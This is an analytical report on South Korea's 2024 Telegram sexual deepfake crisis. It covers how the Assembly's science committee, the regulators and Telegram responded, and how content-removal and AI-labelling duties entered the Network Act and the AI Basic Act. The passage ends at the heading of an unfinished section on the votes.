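# Korea's Science and ICT Committee and the 2024 Deepfake Sexual Abuse Crisis

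## The 2024 deepfake crisis and the committee's part of the response

In late August 2024, South Korean journalists and internet users uncovered large numbers of chat rooms on Telegram, a foreign messaging app, where people made and traded sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew. Sexual deepfakes are sexual images or videos made with AI that use a real person's face or body without consent. Street protests, a police crackdown and a rush of bills in the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, followed within days. Part of the response fell to the Assembly's standing Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee ("the committee"). It oversaw the regulators of online content and handled both the main law on platforms' duties and the AI bill then in preparation, but not the criminal law on sexual offences.

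### What came to light

The first large case of the year became public in May. Two graduates of Seoul National University had made about 2,000 sexual deepfakes between July 2021 and April 2024 and spread them through dozens of Telegram rooms. The case had 61 victims, 12 of them women from the same university. These details come from *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report by the researcher Baek Mi-yeon and the lawyer Park Bo-ram for a public foundation in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul.

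The case at Inha University in Incheon came next, in the second half of August. *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn as digital sex crime surges* (Lee, 2024) described a chat room with around 1,200 participants, active since 2020, where members had shared altered images of more than 30 female students along with their phone numbers and addresses. Police eventually caught 15 men over images of 17 Inha students, according to 백 and 박.

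Reporters then found rooms for other universities, middle and high schools, and military units. In some, members shared links to automated programs that turned ordinary photographs into sexual images; in others, they swapped the finished images. One channel with about 133,400 subscribers took photographs from its users to turn into sexual images. *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024) reported that perpetrators copied photographs from victims' social media accounts or secretly photographed women at home and at school. Some rooms had names such as "mutual acquaintance room". Many admitted people only by invitation, so nobody knows how many rooms there were. Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, told Gong that people victimised by someone they know "lose trust in their communities".

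Lists of affected schools spread online from 25 August and were still unverified when Lee wrote about them. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a history of digital sexual violence in Korea, also gives the often-repeated total of more than 500 schools, but that figure deserves some caution. The Education Ministry's count is firmer but narrower. Between January and 6 September 2024, schools passed on 434 reports involving 617 victims, including 588 pupils and 27 teachers.

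### How large the problem was

백 and 박 assembled the main official series from police and regulators' releases.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to police | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 (to 25 October) |
| Offences in police crime statistics | 259 | 170 | 168 | 550 |
| Suspects | 78 | 85 | 120 | 506 (to 25 October) |
| Suspects in their teens | 51 | 52 | 91 | 411 (to 25 October) |
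| KCSC correction requests | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,107 |

The police figure used most often during the crisis was 297 cases reported from January to July 2024, up from 77 in the same months of 2023. Police gave these figures to the Assembly's Gender Equality and Family Committee on 4 September, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Nearly Quadruple... Most Suspects Are Teenagers*. By late October the count had more than tripled. Much of that growth came after the news broke and police opened a seven-month crackdown, when victims had more reason to come forward, so it cannot all be new abuse.

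The two police series differ. In 2021 the crime statistics recorded more offences than there were reports, but in 2024 they recorded far fewer. One likely reason for the 2024 gap is that sexual deepfakes of minors can count as child sexual exploitation material, which the statistics list separately.

Of the 178 suspects police had identified by July, 131 were teenagers, or 73.6%. By 25 October the share had risen to 81.2%, and 78 of the teenagers were under 14, too young for criminal punishment in Korea. These figures cover only identified suspects, and Gong noted that the arrest rate for fake sexual material was only 48% in 2023. A classmate is probably easier to trace than a stranger behind an anonymous account, so teenagers may make up a larger share of suspects than of offenders. The pattern has nevertheless continued. Police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences in a 2025 crackdown, and over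 90% of the suspects were in their teens or twenties, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026).

The largest numbers came from the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), the body that reviewed online content. It issued 7,187 correction requests over false sexual videos in 2023 and 6,434 from January to July 2024, about 90% of the previous year's total in seven months, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Rush to Propose Multiple Legislations* reported. A correction request is the commission's formal request that a service delete or block specified content. It is a count of regulatory acts, then, and gives no number of victims. A video posted in several places can produce several requests, and none of them proves that a service complied. (Gong described nearly the same number as requests the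 commission had received, but the annual series counts requests it made.)

By the end of 2024 the total had reached 23,107 requests, so more than 70% of them came between August and December, after the KCSC had added a deepfake reporting link to its website and announced that it would double its monitoring staff. Part of the increase is probably due to more people looking for the images.

The best count of victims comes from the national support centre for digital sex crimes, which helped 1,807 people targeted with faked or edited images in 2024. The count covers only people who asked for help. Of these, 97% were women, and 92.3% were in their twenties or younger.

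### The claim that 53% of victims are Korean

On 5 September 2024 the committee held a forum on eradicating sexual deepfakes. Its chair, Choi Min-hee, said that "about 53% of victims of deepfake pornography worldwide are Korean" and that anyone could become a victim, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Unite After a Long Time*.

The number comes from *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by Security Hero, a US cybersecurity company. Its analysts examined ten leading deepfake pornography websites and 85 channels on platforms such as YouTube and Vimeo in July and August 2023, and reported a total of 95,820 videos. The Star's *Rising tide of deepfake pornography targets K-pop stars* (2024) quoted the company's finding that "South Korean singers and actresses constitute 53 per cent of the individuals featured". Entertainers made up 94% of the people identified.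 The Korea Times' *South Korea most targeted by deepfake crimes worldwide* (2024) reported that eight of the ten most depicted people were Korean singers, and that the most depicted singer appeared in 1,595 videos. Euronews (2023) reported that the analysts attributed the high share of Koreans to K-pop's global popularity.

Later accounts soon no longer limited the claim to singers and actresses. The Korea Times wrote of people "of South Korean nationality" a week before Choi spoke of victims worldwide. By November 2025, Bae had described the Korean majority in *The paradox of digital safety* as ranging "from pop idols and actors to students and minors". In 2026, Cha and colleagues repeated that more than half of victims are South Korean women.

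The sample cannot support any of this. It came from open websites with an international audience, where uploaders choose famous faces, and it would have missed invitation-only Telegram rooms. It also predates the crisis by a year. It does support the claim that in mid-2023, Korean women in entertainment were the largest national group in deepfake pornography on the big public sites. The South Korean share may also have grown since 2019, when the company Deeptrace put it at 25%, though on a smaller set of sites.

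Surveys are a better guide to the risk for ordinary people. In November 2024 the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice surveyed 2,145 middle and high school pupils, and 2.8% said that someone had used their image in an illegal deepfake. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries including South Korea, found an overall rate of 2.2%. The surveys differ too much in their questions and the ages of respondents for their results to be ranked. Choi's warning that anyone could be a victim was sound, but the evidence for it was in the school and police reports.

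### The committee and the bodies it oversees

A standing committee of the National Assembly examines bills in its field before the full Assembly votes on them. It also questions the ministers and agency heads it oversees, especially during the parliamentary audit each autumn. Three of the bodies this committee oversees were relevant to deepfakes.

The KCSC decided whether online material was illegal under the Network Act, Korea's main law on online content, and sent out correction requests. A subcommittee dealt with sexual images. Overseas sites usually ignored these requests, so the KCSC then asked Korean internet providers to block access, but the original stayed online for everyone else. The Korea Communications Commission (KCC), the actual regulator, could order platforms to act and could sanction them. Both bodies were replaced in the autumn of 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT)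 is in charge of technology policy and research, including work on detecting deepfakes, and is responsible for the AI Basic Act, the framework law on AI that the Assembly passed in December 2024.

Choi, who chaired the committee in 2024, belonged to the Democratic Party, which was then in opposition to President Yoon Suk Yeol but held a majority in the Assembly. Choi Hyung-doo led the members of Yoon's People Power Party and did much to organise the September forum. Such cooperation was unusual that summer, when the two parties were fighting in this committee over control of the KCC. The KCC helps choose the boards of the public broadcasters KBS and MBC, so whoever controls it can influence who runs television news. The Democrats passed bills to change how those boards are chosen, and Yoon vetoed them in August. After a three-day confirmation hearing in July, Yoon appointed Lee Jin-sook to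 head the KCC. The Assembly impeached Lee on 2 August, two days after the appointment. Lee's suspension left the five-seat KCC with one working commissioner when the deepfake story broke.

The committee had faced sexual exploitation on Telegram before. The 2019 "Nth Room" case exposed a network of Telegram rooms whose operators blackmailed women and girls into producing sexual and often violent material. On 23 March 2020 the committee's chair at the time, Roh Woong-rae, called for a meeting of the full committee. Citing figures from Roh's office, Koo reported in *Measures Against 'Sexual Exploitation' in Nth Room Case* that the KCSC had acted that year against 198 Telegram chats and 17 on Discord, another messaging service. It had asked Telegram to act voluntarily on 143 of the Telegram chats and issued correction requests for the other 55, where voluntary action had failed.

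Two days later the committee passed a "Resolution for Eradicating Sexual Crimes in Digital Spaces such as Telegram". Park's *National Assembly Science and ICT Committee Passes Resolution* reports that the members criticised the limits of the government's measures and promised to take the lead against such crimes. Their most concrete request was for other committees to stop offenders in serious child abuse and domestic violence cases from getting lighter sentences on grounds of mental or physical disability. A resolution does not change the law, so the committee could express alarm and press its regulators, but it depended on other committees for changes to punishment, as it did again in 2024.

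Committee member Kim Sang-hee had seen the problem coming. In September 2021, after an arrest over faked sexual images of about 70 celebrities and ordinary people, Kim argued that the government must intervene directly when AI seriously harms people, according to Cha's *1400 Cases of 'Fake Pornographic' Deepfakes... Kim Sang-hee Calls for Technology Regulation*.

### Who changed the criminal law

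Between 27 August and 4 September 2024, members of the Assembly filed 28 bills on deepfakes. Eighteen would have amended the special act on the punishment of sexual violence crimes, which the Legislation and Judiciary Committee handles. The Gender Equality and Family Committee took up support for victims and questioned the police. Bills to amend the Network Act went to the science committee. Two of these were filed on the first day, compared with five on sexual violence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Punishment for Possession of Deepfake Sexual Crime Materials*. The science committee held its own forum, with officials of the KCC and KCSC and a vice president of Meta Korea on the panel. Even there, one of the two main speakers, Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University, called for copying, possession and viewing to be punished, a matter for another committee.

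Korea had already outlawed making sexual deepfakes in March 2020, through Article 14-2 of the sexual violence act. The article's weakness was that prosecutors had to show that the maker meant to distribute the material, so making an image to keep, or only watching one, was not an offence under it. 백 and 박 cite Han Min-kyung's analysis of 124 trial judgments, in which conviction depended on this intent. Of the defendants, 48.8% received suspended sentences.

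In September 2024, 6,000 women rallied in Seoul, chanting "Punish creators, distributors, and viewers alike", as Cha and colleagues recount. On 26 September the Assembly voted to punish all three groups, though not equally. The amended article, in force since 16 October, no longer requires intent to distribute. Making or distributing a sexual deepfake against the person's will carries up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to ₩50 million, and distributing one online for profit carries at least three years. Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches one faces up to three years or a fine of up to ₩30 million, about $22,000. (Lee (2025), in *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*, gives ₩50 million for viewing, but that is the maximum for making and distributing.) Companion amendments made it a separate offence to threaten minors with sexual material of them, required the police to ask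 the KCSC to delete such material, and gave the victim support centres a legal basis.

The article still protects only real people. Huh Young and nine other Democratic Party members introduced a bill that would apply the same maximum penalties to AI-made sexual images of fictional people who could pass for real ones. The bill was before a Legislation and Judiciary subcommittee in August 2026. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) linked the bill to cases such as that of a man in Goyang who was acquitted because the evidence did not establish that the women in his images existed.

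Other bodies were responsible for punishment, so the science committee worked on the services that carried the images and the tools used to make them. It pressed the regulators over Telegram, which began promising to cooperate in September 2024. It also handled the AI Basic Act and the November 2024 amendment to the Network Act.

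## Should platforms have to remove the images? The committee, the regulators and Telegram

Kim Tae-gyu, the KCC's acting chair and only working commissioner, appeared before the committee on 28 August 2024, three days after the first lists of affected schools spread online. Kim offered to study whether the KCC could make Telegram delete sexual deepfakes and stop users from sharing them. The offer covered only the parts of the app that anyone can enter, because the rest of Telegram works through what Kim called "secret chat rooms". If a service ignored the KCSC, the KCC could already order it to act and could seek criminal charges. Kim was warier about new duties for platforms in general, which might conflict with fundamental rights, and the commission had no settled view on them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Taegyu "Considering Mandatory Measures to Delete and Prevent Distribution"*.

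Telegram had carried such images for years while the KCC held that power. This was largely because of the correction request, the procedure that comes before a KCC order.

### How a correction request works

A case starts when a member of the public reports an image or one of the KCSC's monitors finds one. The subcommittee on digital sex crimes then decides whether the image is illegal. According to 백 and 박, the subcommittee relied on Article 44-7 of the Network Act, which bans the circulation of obscene images, and dealt with faked sexual images, secretly filmed ones and posts that revealed a victim's identity.

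If the image is on a Korean service, the KCSC asks the service to delete it. But most sexual deepfakes were on foreign services, where the KCSC had to rely on blocking access. The case goes to the KCC only if a company fails to act.

The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram Access Block Measures Remain Limited to Dozens Over Several Years* gave the KCSC's count of blocks for false sexual videos. The commission had submitted the count to Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Nam-hee.

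| | 2022 | 2023 | January–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 13 | 38 | 34 |
| X | 484 | 354 | 171 |
| All services | 3,574 | 7,187 | 6,434 |

The newspaper attributed the figures in the last row to file-sharing sites and other platforms, but they match the KCSC's totals for all services. Telegram accounted for about 0.5 per cent of the requests in both 2023 and the first seven months of 2024.

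That does not show that Telegram carried few images. A KCSC official explained that many distributors had "blown up" the room or moved its members to a spare one, known as a "shelter", before a block took effect. Monitors also had to find the invitation-only rooms before they could act on them.

On the day Kim Tae-gyu spoke to the committee, KCSC chairman Ryu Hee-lim announced emergency measures. Counsellors would take reports around the clock, and the commission would review cases electronically so that images could be deleted or blocked within 24 hours. It would refer malicious distributors to the police immediately and set up a council with Telegram, X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the big Korean portals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC "Deepfake Sexual Crime Reports Accepted 24/7... In Consultation with Platforms"*. The KCSC would also double its monitoring staff from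 70 and open a face-to-face channel with companies that had no Korean office, according to BusinessWorld's *South Korea to ask Telegram, other social media firms to help tackle digital sex crimes*.

Most of these measures could get a removal request out faster, but a foreign company could still ignore it. The promise to double the monitoring staff also looks weaker a year later. By September 2025 the KCSC had nine people dedicated to reviewing digital sex crime material, one more than in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Up Twelvefold... Monitoring Staff Remain Stagnant*. Reviewers and monitors may be separate groups, so the number of monitors could still have doubled, but more monitors would send more cases to the same few reviewers.

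### The case for making platforms look

At the committee's forum on 5 September, Lee Hae-won, a law professor at Kangwon National University, proposed that platforms find and remove the images themselves. Lee called this "detect and take", in contrast to "notice and take", under which a platform deletes an image after the victim reports it. The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC to Discuss Measures Against Deepfake Sex Crimes with Global Platforms* also reported that Lee called for a special law to ensure victims receive reasonable damages.

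The argument is clearly strong in Telegram's case. A victim cannot report an image in a chat room she cannot enter, and may not know that it exists. Much of the material that people do report also stays online. The Asia Business Daily, citing figures the Gender Equality Ministry gave Kim Nam-hee, reported that the national support centre for victims received 938,651 requests to delete illegal footage between 2020 and June 2024, and that about 29% of them, some 270,000, had not led to deletion. The total covers secretly filmed material as well as deepfakes, and it does not separate platforms that refused from sites that nobody could reach.

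A program can recognise a copy of an image that someone has already reported, but a new sexual deepfake is harder to detect. It may look like any other sexual image, and the file doesn't record whether the person in it consented.

In the newspaper's account of the forum, nobody from the regulators or the industry took up Lee's proposal. Shin Young-gyu of the KCC wanted to see first what existing law allowed, and thought doubling the number of KCSC monitors would make prompt handling possible. Lee Dong-su of the KCSC announced a meeting with global platforms in October and letters asking 11 foreign operators to cooperate. Heo Wook, a vice president of Meta's Korean arm, said Meta was already deleting sexual crime material "sufficiently" and put watermarks on AI-generated images even in countries that did not require them. Lee Kyung-hwa, who heads a parents' group that monitors online harms,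 questioned whether users would find the KCSC's fast-track handling good enough.

Some lawmakers wanted to go further. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party proposed requiring online services to act immediately against sexual deepfakes, as they already had to against illegally filmed material. A bill from Lee Soo-jin, also a Democrat, proposed requiring platforms to preserve information about distributors as evidence and give it to investigators on request. In September 2025, Choi Hyung-doo, who had helped organise the committee's forum, and the Democrat Cho In-cheol hosted another forum on children's rights online, which included a talk on strengthening platforms' responsibility for illegal content.

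Supporters could also cite Lee Jung-eun and Oh Hyo-Jung's *A Comparative Study on Deepfake-Based Disinformation Response Policies*, which found that leading countries oblige platforms to detect and delete deepfakes, while Korea relies on separate rules for particular problems. But the foreign laws that 백 and 박 describe require less of platforms than Lee Hae-won asked for. Australia's online safety regulator usually begins with an informal request. If the company refuses and the material is plainly illegal, the regulator can order deletion within 24 hours, with financial penalties if the company disobeys. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image and requires them to prevent its return. Under both laws, a platform can wait for a complaint before it looks for a new image.

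### What the regulators obtained from Telegram

Telegram first responded with a general statement, carried by NDTV, that its moderators watched the public parts of the platform and removed "millions of pieces of harmful content each day".

Telegram became more forthcoming within a week. By 4 September its East Asia representative had emailed the KCSC to confirm that the company had removed 25 items at the commission's request. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Telegram apologised for "miscommunication" and supplied a dedicated email address, and that the KCSC also asked for a hotline. Telegram was under legal pressure too. DW's *South Korea* (2024) noted that the authorities had announced an investigation of the company a day earlier, and that French police had arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in August.

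KCSC officials met Telegram in person on 27 September, though MLex's *South Korea says Telegram agrees to cooperate against AI-aided deepfake crimes* (2024) reported two meetings late that week. Telegram promised zero tolerance of sexual deepfakes, a hotline, regular working meetings and cooperation with the police. It also agreed to act on KCSC requests about other pornography, prostitution, drugs and gambling. Between 3 and 25 September, it had removed 148 items of sexual exploitation material, according to The Korea Times (2024).

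This was a real change. The KCSC had managed only 34 blocks in seven months, and Telegram was now deleting the originals. But the KCSC did not say how many requests it had sent to get the 148 removals, so Telegram's compliance rate cannot be calculated.

Until November, officials had treated foreign platforms without a Korean office as largely outside Korean law, although the Network Act already had an article on acts done overseas. Under a government plan of 6 November, the KCC would treat Telegram as a provider of material harmful to young people, on the grounds that people were posting links and passwords that let strangers into its channels. The KCC could then require Telegram to appoint a youth protection officer and a Korean agent, and fine it for refusing. Naver, Korea's largest portal, and Meta could also face orders and fines if they failed in their duties against illegally filmed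 material, as The Asia Business Daily's *Platforms Face Fines for Failing to Block Distribution of Deepfake Crime Content* reported.

The KCC sent Telegram its demand for an officer the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Communications Commission investigation into distribution of deepfake sexual abuse materials* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Communications Commission investigation into distribution of deepfake sexual abuse materials* (2024) reports that the KCC announced on 19 November that Telegram had complied. The appointment gave regulators a named person to deal with and showed that Telegram would accept at least one duty under Korean law, but it did not oblige Telegram to search its chat rooms.

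The two regulators achieved all of these results, with the police playing a lesser role. The committee had questioned the KCC and given both regulators a public forum, but it took no part in the talks.

Whether Telegram kept its word is much harder to establish. In September 2025, the KCSC told Cho In-cheol that it had made 15,808 correction requests over sexual deepfakes that year up to August, The Asia Business Daily reported. That is roughly 2,000 a month, close to the average for 2024 but well below the monthly average of about 3,300 between August and December 2024. The figure counts requests to every service, so it cannot show how many images Telegram deleted.

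### The October audit

On 21 October the committee held the first separate parliamentary audit of the KCSC, which gave it a chance to question Ryu Hee-lim under oath about Telegram's promises. The committee had planned to examine the KCSC together with the KCC on 7 October. It decided to hold a separate session after Ryu and others failed to attend a hearing on 30 September, not because of deepfakes.

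The committee spent much of the morning arguing over whether Ryu was chairman at all. Five members had elected Ryu in July to head a body that should have nine, and the opposition had recommended none of them. Roh Jong-myeon, a Democrat, addressed the witness as "Mr. Ryu" and asked for the nameplate to be removed. Park Chung-kwon of the People Power Party replied that the Democrats had caused the problem by recommending nobody.

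Members then turned to the "commissioned complaints" affair. Ryu was suspected of using relatives and acquaintances to file complaints against news organisations that had cited recordings published by the investigative outlet Newstapa. Lee Hoon-gi, another Democrat, likened Ryu to a servant of President Yoon and, when Ryu objected, refused to hear any more answers.

On digital sex crimes, the Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee holds first-ever solo audit*, filed that morning, said only that both parties were expected to press for measures against them and that the KCSC had made 42,407 correction requests over such material from January to July. Sexual deepfakes accounted for about 15% of those requests. The article recorded no question about deepfakes and no answer from Ryu on them.

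The quarrel had some bearing on deepfakes. Han Min-su, a Democrat, produced documents showing that in November 2023 Ryu had ordered staff to put an urgent item before the KCSC's reviewers. The item concerned a video that an online outlet had said it would release, showing the president's wife accepting a luxury bag. Han's office saw the order as an attempt to block the video. Ryu answered that the commission moved quickly on matters of public interest. Opposition members therefore had to ask Ryu for faster removal of sexual deepfakes while suspecting him of using the same power against the government's critics.

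Ryu missed another inquiry in March 2025. The committee's 12 opposition members then voted to file charges and called on Ryu to resign, while the governing party's members left the room, The Asia Business Daily reported.

### The November amendment to the Network Act

On 14 November 2024 the Assembly passed the committee's own measure on platforms, an amendment to the Network Act. The amendment did not adopt Lee Hae-won's model. It added Article 4-2, titled "Policy measures to prevent harm caused by synthesized videos, etc." Under the preceding Article 4, the science minister or the KCC "shall formulate policies" on network use and user protection, in the English text from 법제처, the Ministry of Government Legislation.

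The Act sets out platforms' duties in other articles. Article 44-7 bans the circulation of illegal information, Article 44-9 covers the staff responsible for preventing the spread of illegally filmed material, and Article 64-5 requires transparency reports. The government had listed all three as existing duties a week before the vote. Judging by its title and position, Article 4-2 directs ministries to make policy on deepfakes and gives platforms no new duty to delete them. A ministry can use such a policy to recommend action, but companies can decline.

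The Assembly also allowed undercover investigations of digital sex crimes against adults that day, with 272 of the 273 members present in favour, and authorised the police to ask the communications regulator to have sexual deepfakes deleted, according to Viet Nam News' *Republic of Korea permits undercover probes of digital sex crimes* (2024).

### Objections to removal duties

Nine days later Oh Kyoungmi, a researcher at the digital rights group Open Net Korea, argued for restraint at a debate hosted by an organisation formed in response to the Nth Room case. Oh accepted that sexual deepfakes of real people are illegal and that platforms must remove them once they know about them. The disagreement was over who should search for the images and who should decide.

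Oh argued in Open Net Korea's *Recap of The Debate "Is It Okay To Use Telegram"* (2024) that stricter rules often make platforms check everything users post, before and after it appears. Large companies can afford that and newcomers may not, so regulation could entrench the firms it targets. Exempting small services would address the concern about competition, but a detection duty would still expose posts on large services to scanning. Open Net was already contesting such scanning in court. According to the group, a constitutional complaint filed in March 2021 against the "Nth Room prevention law", a provision of the Telecommunications Business Act on illegal content, was still pending at the end of 2024.

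Oh also objected to giving the police power over removal. Oh argued that officers could tell a platform about illegal material, but that the platform should not be liable for taking time to judge whether they were right. The November legislation partly met this concern, because police requests go to the regulator, which can refuse them. Open Net did not trust the regulator either, and had condemned the KCSC for blocking a 45-second satirical video of President Yoon at police request. This distrust is the strongest part of Open Net's case, because the KCSC's record supports it. The argument is weaker against a duty limited to sexual images of identifiable people, which leave far less room for political judgement than satire or news.

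Oh thinks blocking all of Telegram would be worse. It would cut off much lawful speech, including by women's groups that keep years of records on the app. Many activists had moved there from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging service, to escape government surveillance. A boycott would probably fail too, since well-meaning users would leave and offenders would have little reason to follow.

### The duties in force since July 2026

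A further amendment to the Network Act took effect on 7 July 2026. It requires social networks, online communities and video-sharing sites that average at least a million daily users to adopt policies for identifying and handling illegal information and "false or manipulated" information. They must also process complaints and publish reports on what they have done, as Shin & Kim's *Cabinet Approves Enforcement Decree Amendment to the Network Act to Curb Misinformation* (2026) sets out.

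Most of the controversy concerned false information. The technology trade group CCIA objected in *Proposed Amendments to Korea's Network Act to Control Content* (2025) that companies would have to police a vaguely defined category as well as illegal content. The lawyer Song Ji-won warned that a platform might take down an entire video over one untrue sentence, according to JURIST's *South Korea assembly passes controversial 'fake news' bill amid free press fears*. JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026) reported that content must meet several tests to count as false or manipulated, including that the person who shared it knew it was false and meant to cause harm or gain an unfair benefit. It also reported that opinion, satire and parody are exempt.

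Sexual deepfakes do not have to pass those tests because they were already illegal under Article 44-7. A large platform's policy must therefore deal with them as illegal information. The law requires a policy, a complaints process and a report, but it does not impose Lee Hae-won's general duty to detect. Shin & Kim's summary mentions no fixed deadline for deletion like those in US and Australian law.

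The complaints process could be difficult for victims. Anyone who reports an item must give its exact location, evidence, and their own name and contact details. Someone who has only heard that her picture is in a classmate's chat room may be unable to give its location and afraid to identify herself. Courts can now award up to five times the proven loss, which partly achieves what Lee Hae-won wanted from a compensation law. But these awards apply only to people who earn money from posting and have a large audience, so they would cover few of the teenagers who trade images in chat rooms.

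JURIST named YouTube, Instagram and X among the platforms covered by the law, but it is uncertain whether Telegram is covered, since that depends on its number of daily users. *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (Lee, 2026) reported that Ryu Shin-hwan, a commissioner at the KCC's successor (not the former KCSC chairman), told a government broadcaster that the law did not reach private conversations on KakaoTalk or Telegram, though it might cover open chat rooms that anyone could join. Ryu was answering fears about the policing of false information, but he drew much the same line as Kim Tae-gyu had in August 2024. On that reading, the new duties could apply to a public Telegram channel if Telegram has enough users, but probably not to an invitation-only room where pupils swap pictures of a classmate.

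## Should AI-generated content carry a label? How the duty entered the AI Basic Act

A labelling duty applies to the company whose software produces an image, earlier than a removal duty, which deals with images already circulating. The label gives people who see the image a way to know that AI made it. It may be a notice that anyone can read or a watermark that only software can detect.

In April 2024, four months before the Telegram rooms came to light, the Seoul law firm Hwawoo's newsletter *생성형 AI의 국제규제 동향* (2024) listed the harms that were pushing governments towards such rules. Fraudsters in Hong Kong had impersonated a victim's colleagues in a deepfake video meeting and stolen about ₩34 billion. In the United States and Argentina, people had posted AI-made posters and videos to smear rival candidates. The list also included pornographic fakes of K-pop idols. Labels are more obviously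 useful against fraud and smears, which tend to fail once people know the material is fake, than against pornography, which can humiliate the person depicted even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### The bills before August 2024

The committee's first AI bill had stalled long before the crisis. A subcommittee approved it in February 2023, but a year later the full committee had not voted. The plans included mandatory watermarks. According to *Watermarking AI-Generated Content Mandatory in US and EU*, in Asia Economy (The Asia Business Daily), civic groups objected mainly to the principle of "permit first, regulate later", under which the state would leave AI development alone unless it harmed life, safety or rights. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*, by Andrews, cites the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, who said that worries about generative AI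 and deepfakes had also delayed the bill. The bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Two members had meanwhile proposed adding a labelling duty to existing laws. In May 2023 Lee Sang-heon, a Democrat, proposed amending the Content Industry Promotion Act, which covers industries such as film, games and music. That December Kim Seung-su of the People Power Party proposed amending the Network Act. In February 2024 Kim Myung-joo, later one of the main speakers at the committee's deepfake forum, told Asia Economy that watermarks were technically easy to add to anything except text, and that the Assembly should require them by amending existing laws rather than wait for a basic law that still needed public debate.

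Kim was right to worry about delay, because the AI Basic Act took effect almost two years later. But the amendments were not ready either, because lawmakers still disagreed about which content needed a label, what it should look like and how to enforce the duty.

Some critics feared that a compulsory label could discourage people who use AI as an ordinary tool with no intention of deceiving anyone, such as an illustrator generating a background or a photographer correcting colours. The concern persisted after the law passed, and in July 2026 the Democrat Kim Woo-young proposed exempting this kind of simple editing, as 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*.

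### The ministry's promise and the September hearing

On 28 August 2024, the day Kim Tae-gyu answered the committee's questions about Telegram, MSIT proposed labels for AI-generated content. Kim Nam-chul, the ministry's director general for information and communication policy, told a science forum that it was preparing to put "a watermark system related to fake news and deepfakes" into the AI Basic Act. He acknowledged that Telegram, where the deepfakes were spreading, had no servers in Korea, so officials could do little even when they knew of a violation. Schools would also have to teach pupils to reject illegal uses of the technology, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*.

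On 1 September Kim Jang-gyeom of the People Power Party proposed amending the Network Act to place a duty on platforms instead. Portals and platforms above a certain size would have to provide a function for labelling AI-made content or pay a fine of up to ₩10 million, The Asia Business Daily reported.

An AI company can mark a file as soon as its software makes it, but has no control over files made with other software. A platform receives files from every kind of tool, including tools whose makers ignore Korean law, but must find out which files are synthetic before it can label them. Kim's labelling function would apparently have left identifying them to the uploader, and a pupil posting a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no reason to use it. The bill might also have changed little for a company such as Meta, which told the committee's forum that it already watermarked AI images.

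Members of both parties discussed the AI bills on 3 September, and the committee held a public hearing on 24 September. By then members had submitted ten AI bills, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). Many participants wanted a short law. Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, recommended a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could refine later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to set only basic principles for every sector, with separate rules for each field. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic group, stressed effective enforcement.

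The newspaper's account mentioned deepfakes only as a concern of civic groups, who feared that a law devoted to promoting industry would neglect such misuse. The paper described a more familiar division between the parties, in which the People Power Party stressed industrial growth and the Democrats stressed safety rules. Choi Min-hee, the chair, urged members to combine their bills.

### Whether the crisis produced the labelling duty

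The joint opinion *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (31 October 2024), by PSPD and three other civic groups, compares the 11 AI bills then pending. A student paper, *인공지능 단일법 제정의 방향성* (2024), gives the filing dates of the first six. The table lists the bills in order of official number.

| Lead sponsor | Side in 2024 | Filed in 2024 | Notice and labels for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Governing | 31 May | Yes |
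| Jeong Jeom-sik | Governing | 17 June | Yes |
| Cho In-cheol | Opposition | 19 June | No |
| Kim Sung-won | Governing | 19 June | No |
| Min Hyung-bae | Opposition | 28 June | Yes |
| Kwon Chil-seung | Opposition | 4 July | No |
| Han Min-su | Opposition | Between July and October | Yes |
| Hwang Hee | Opposition | Between July and October | No |
| Bae Jun-young | Governing | Between July and October | Yes |
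| Lee Hoon-gi | Opposition | Between July and October | Yes |
| Kim Woo-young | Opposition | Between July and October | No |

The labelling duty predated the crisis. Three of the first six bills included it, beginning with Ahn's on 31 May, as did three of the next five. When Kim Nam-chul promised a watermark requirement in August, members of the governing party had been proposing labels for almost three months. Three of the four governing-party bills included the duty, compared with three of the seven opposition bills, so it was not an opposition demand that the crisis forced on a reluctant government.

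The committee eventually merged 19 bills, eight of which the civic groups' comparison did not cover. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists their sponsors, who include Choi Min-hee but not Kim Jang-gyeom. One of those bills may have influenced the final law's separate paragraph on realistic fakes. But that idea, too, could have arisen without a Korean scandal, since the EU's AI Act already imposed transparency duties on deepfakes and chatbots, as the student paper noted.

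### The votes

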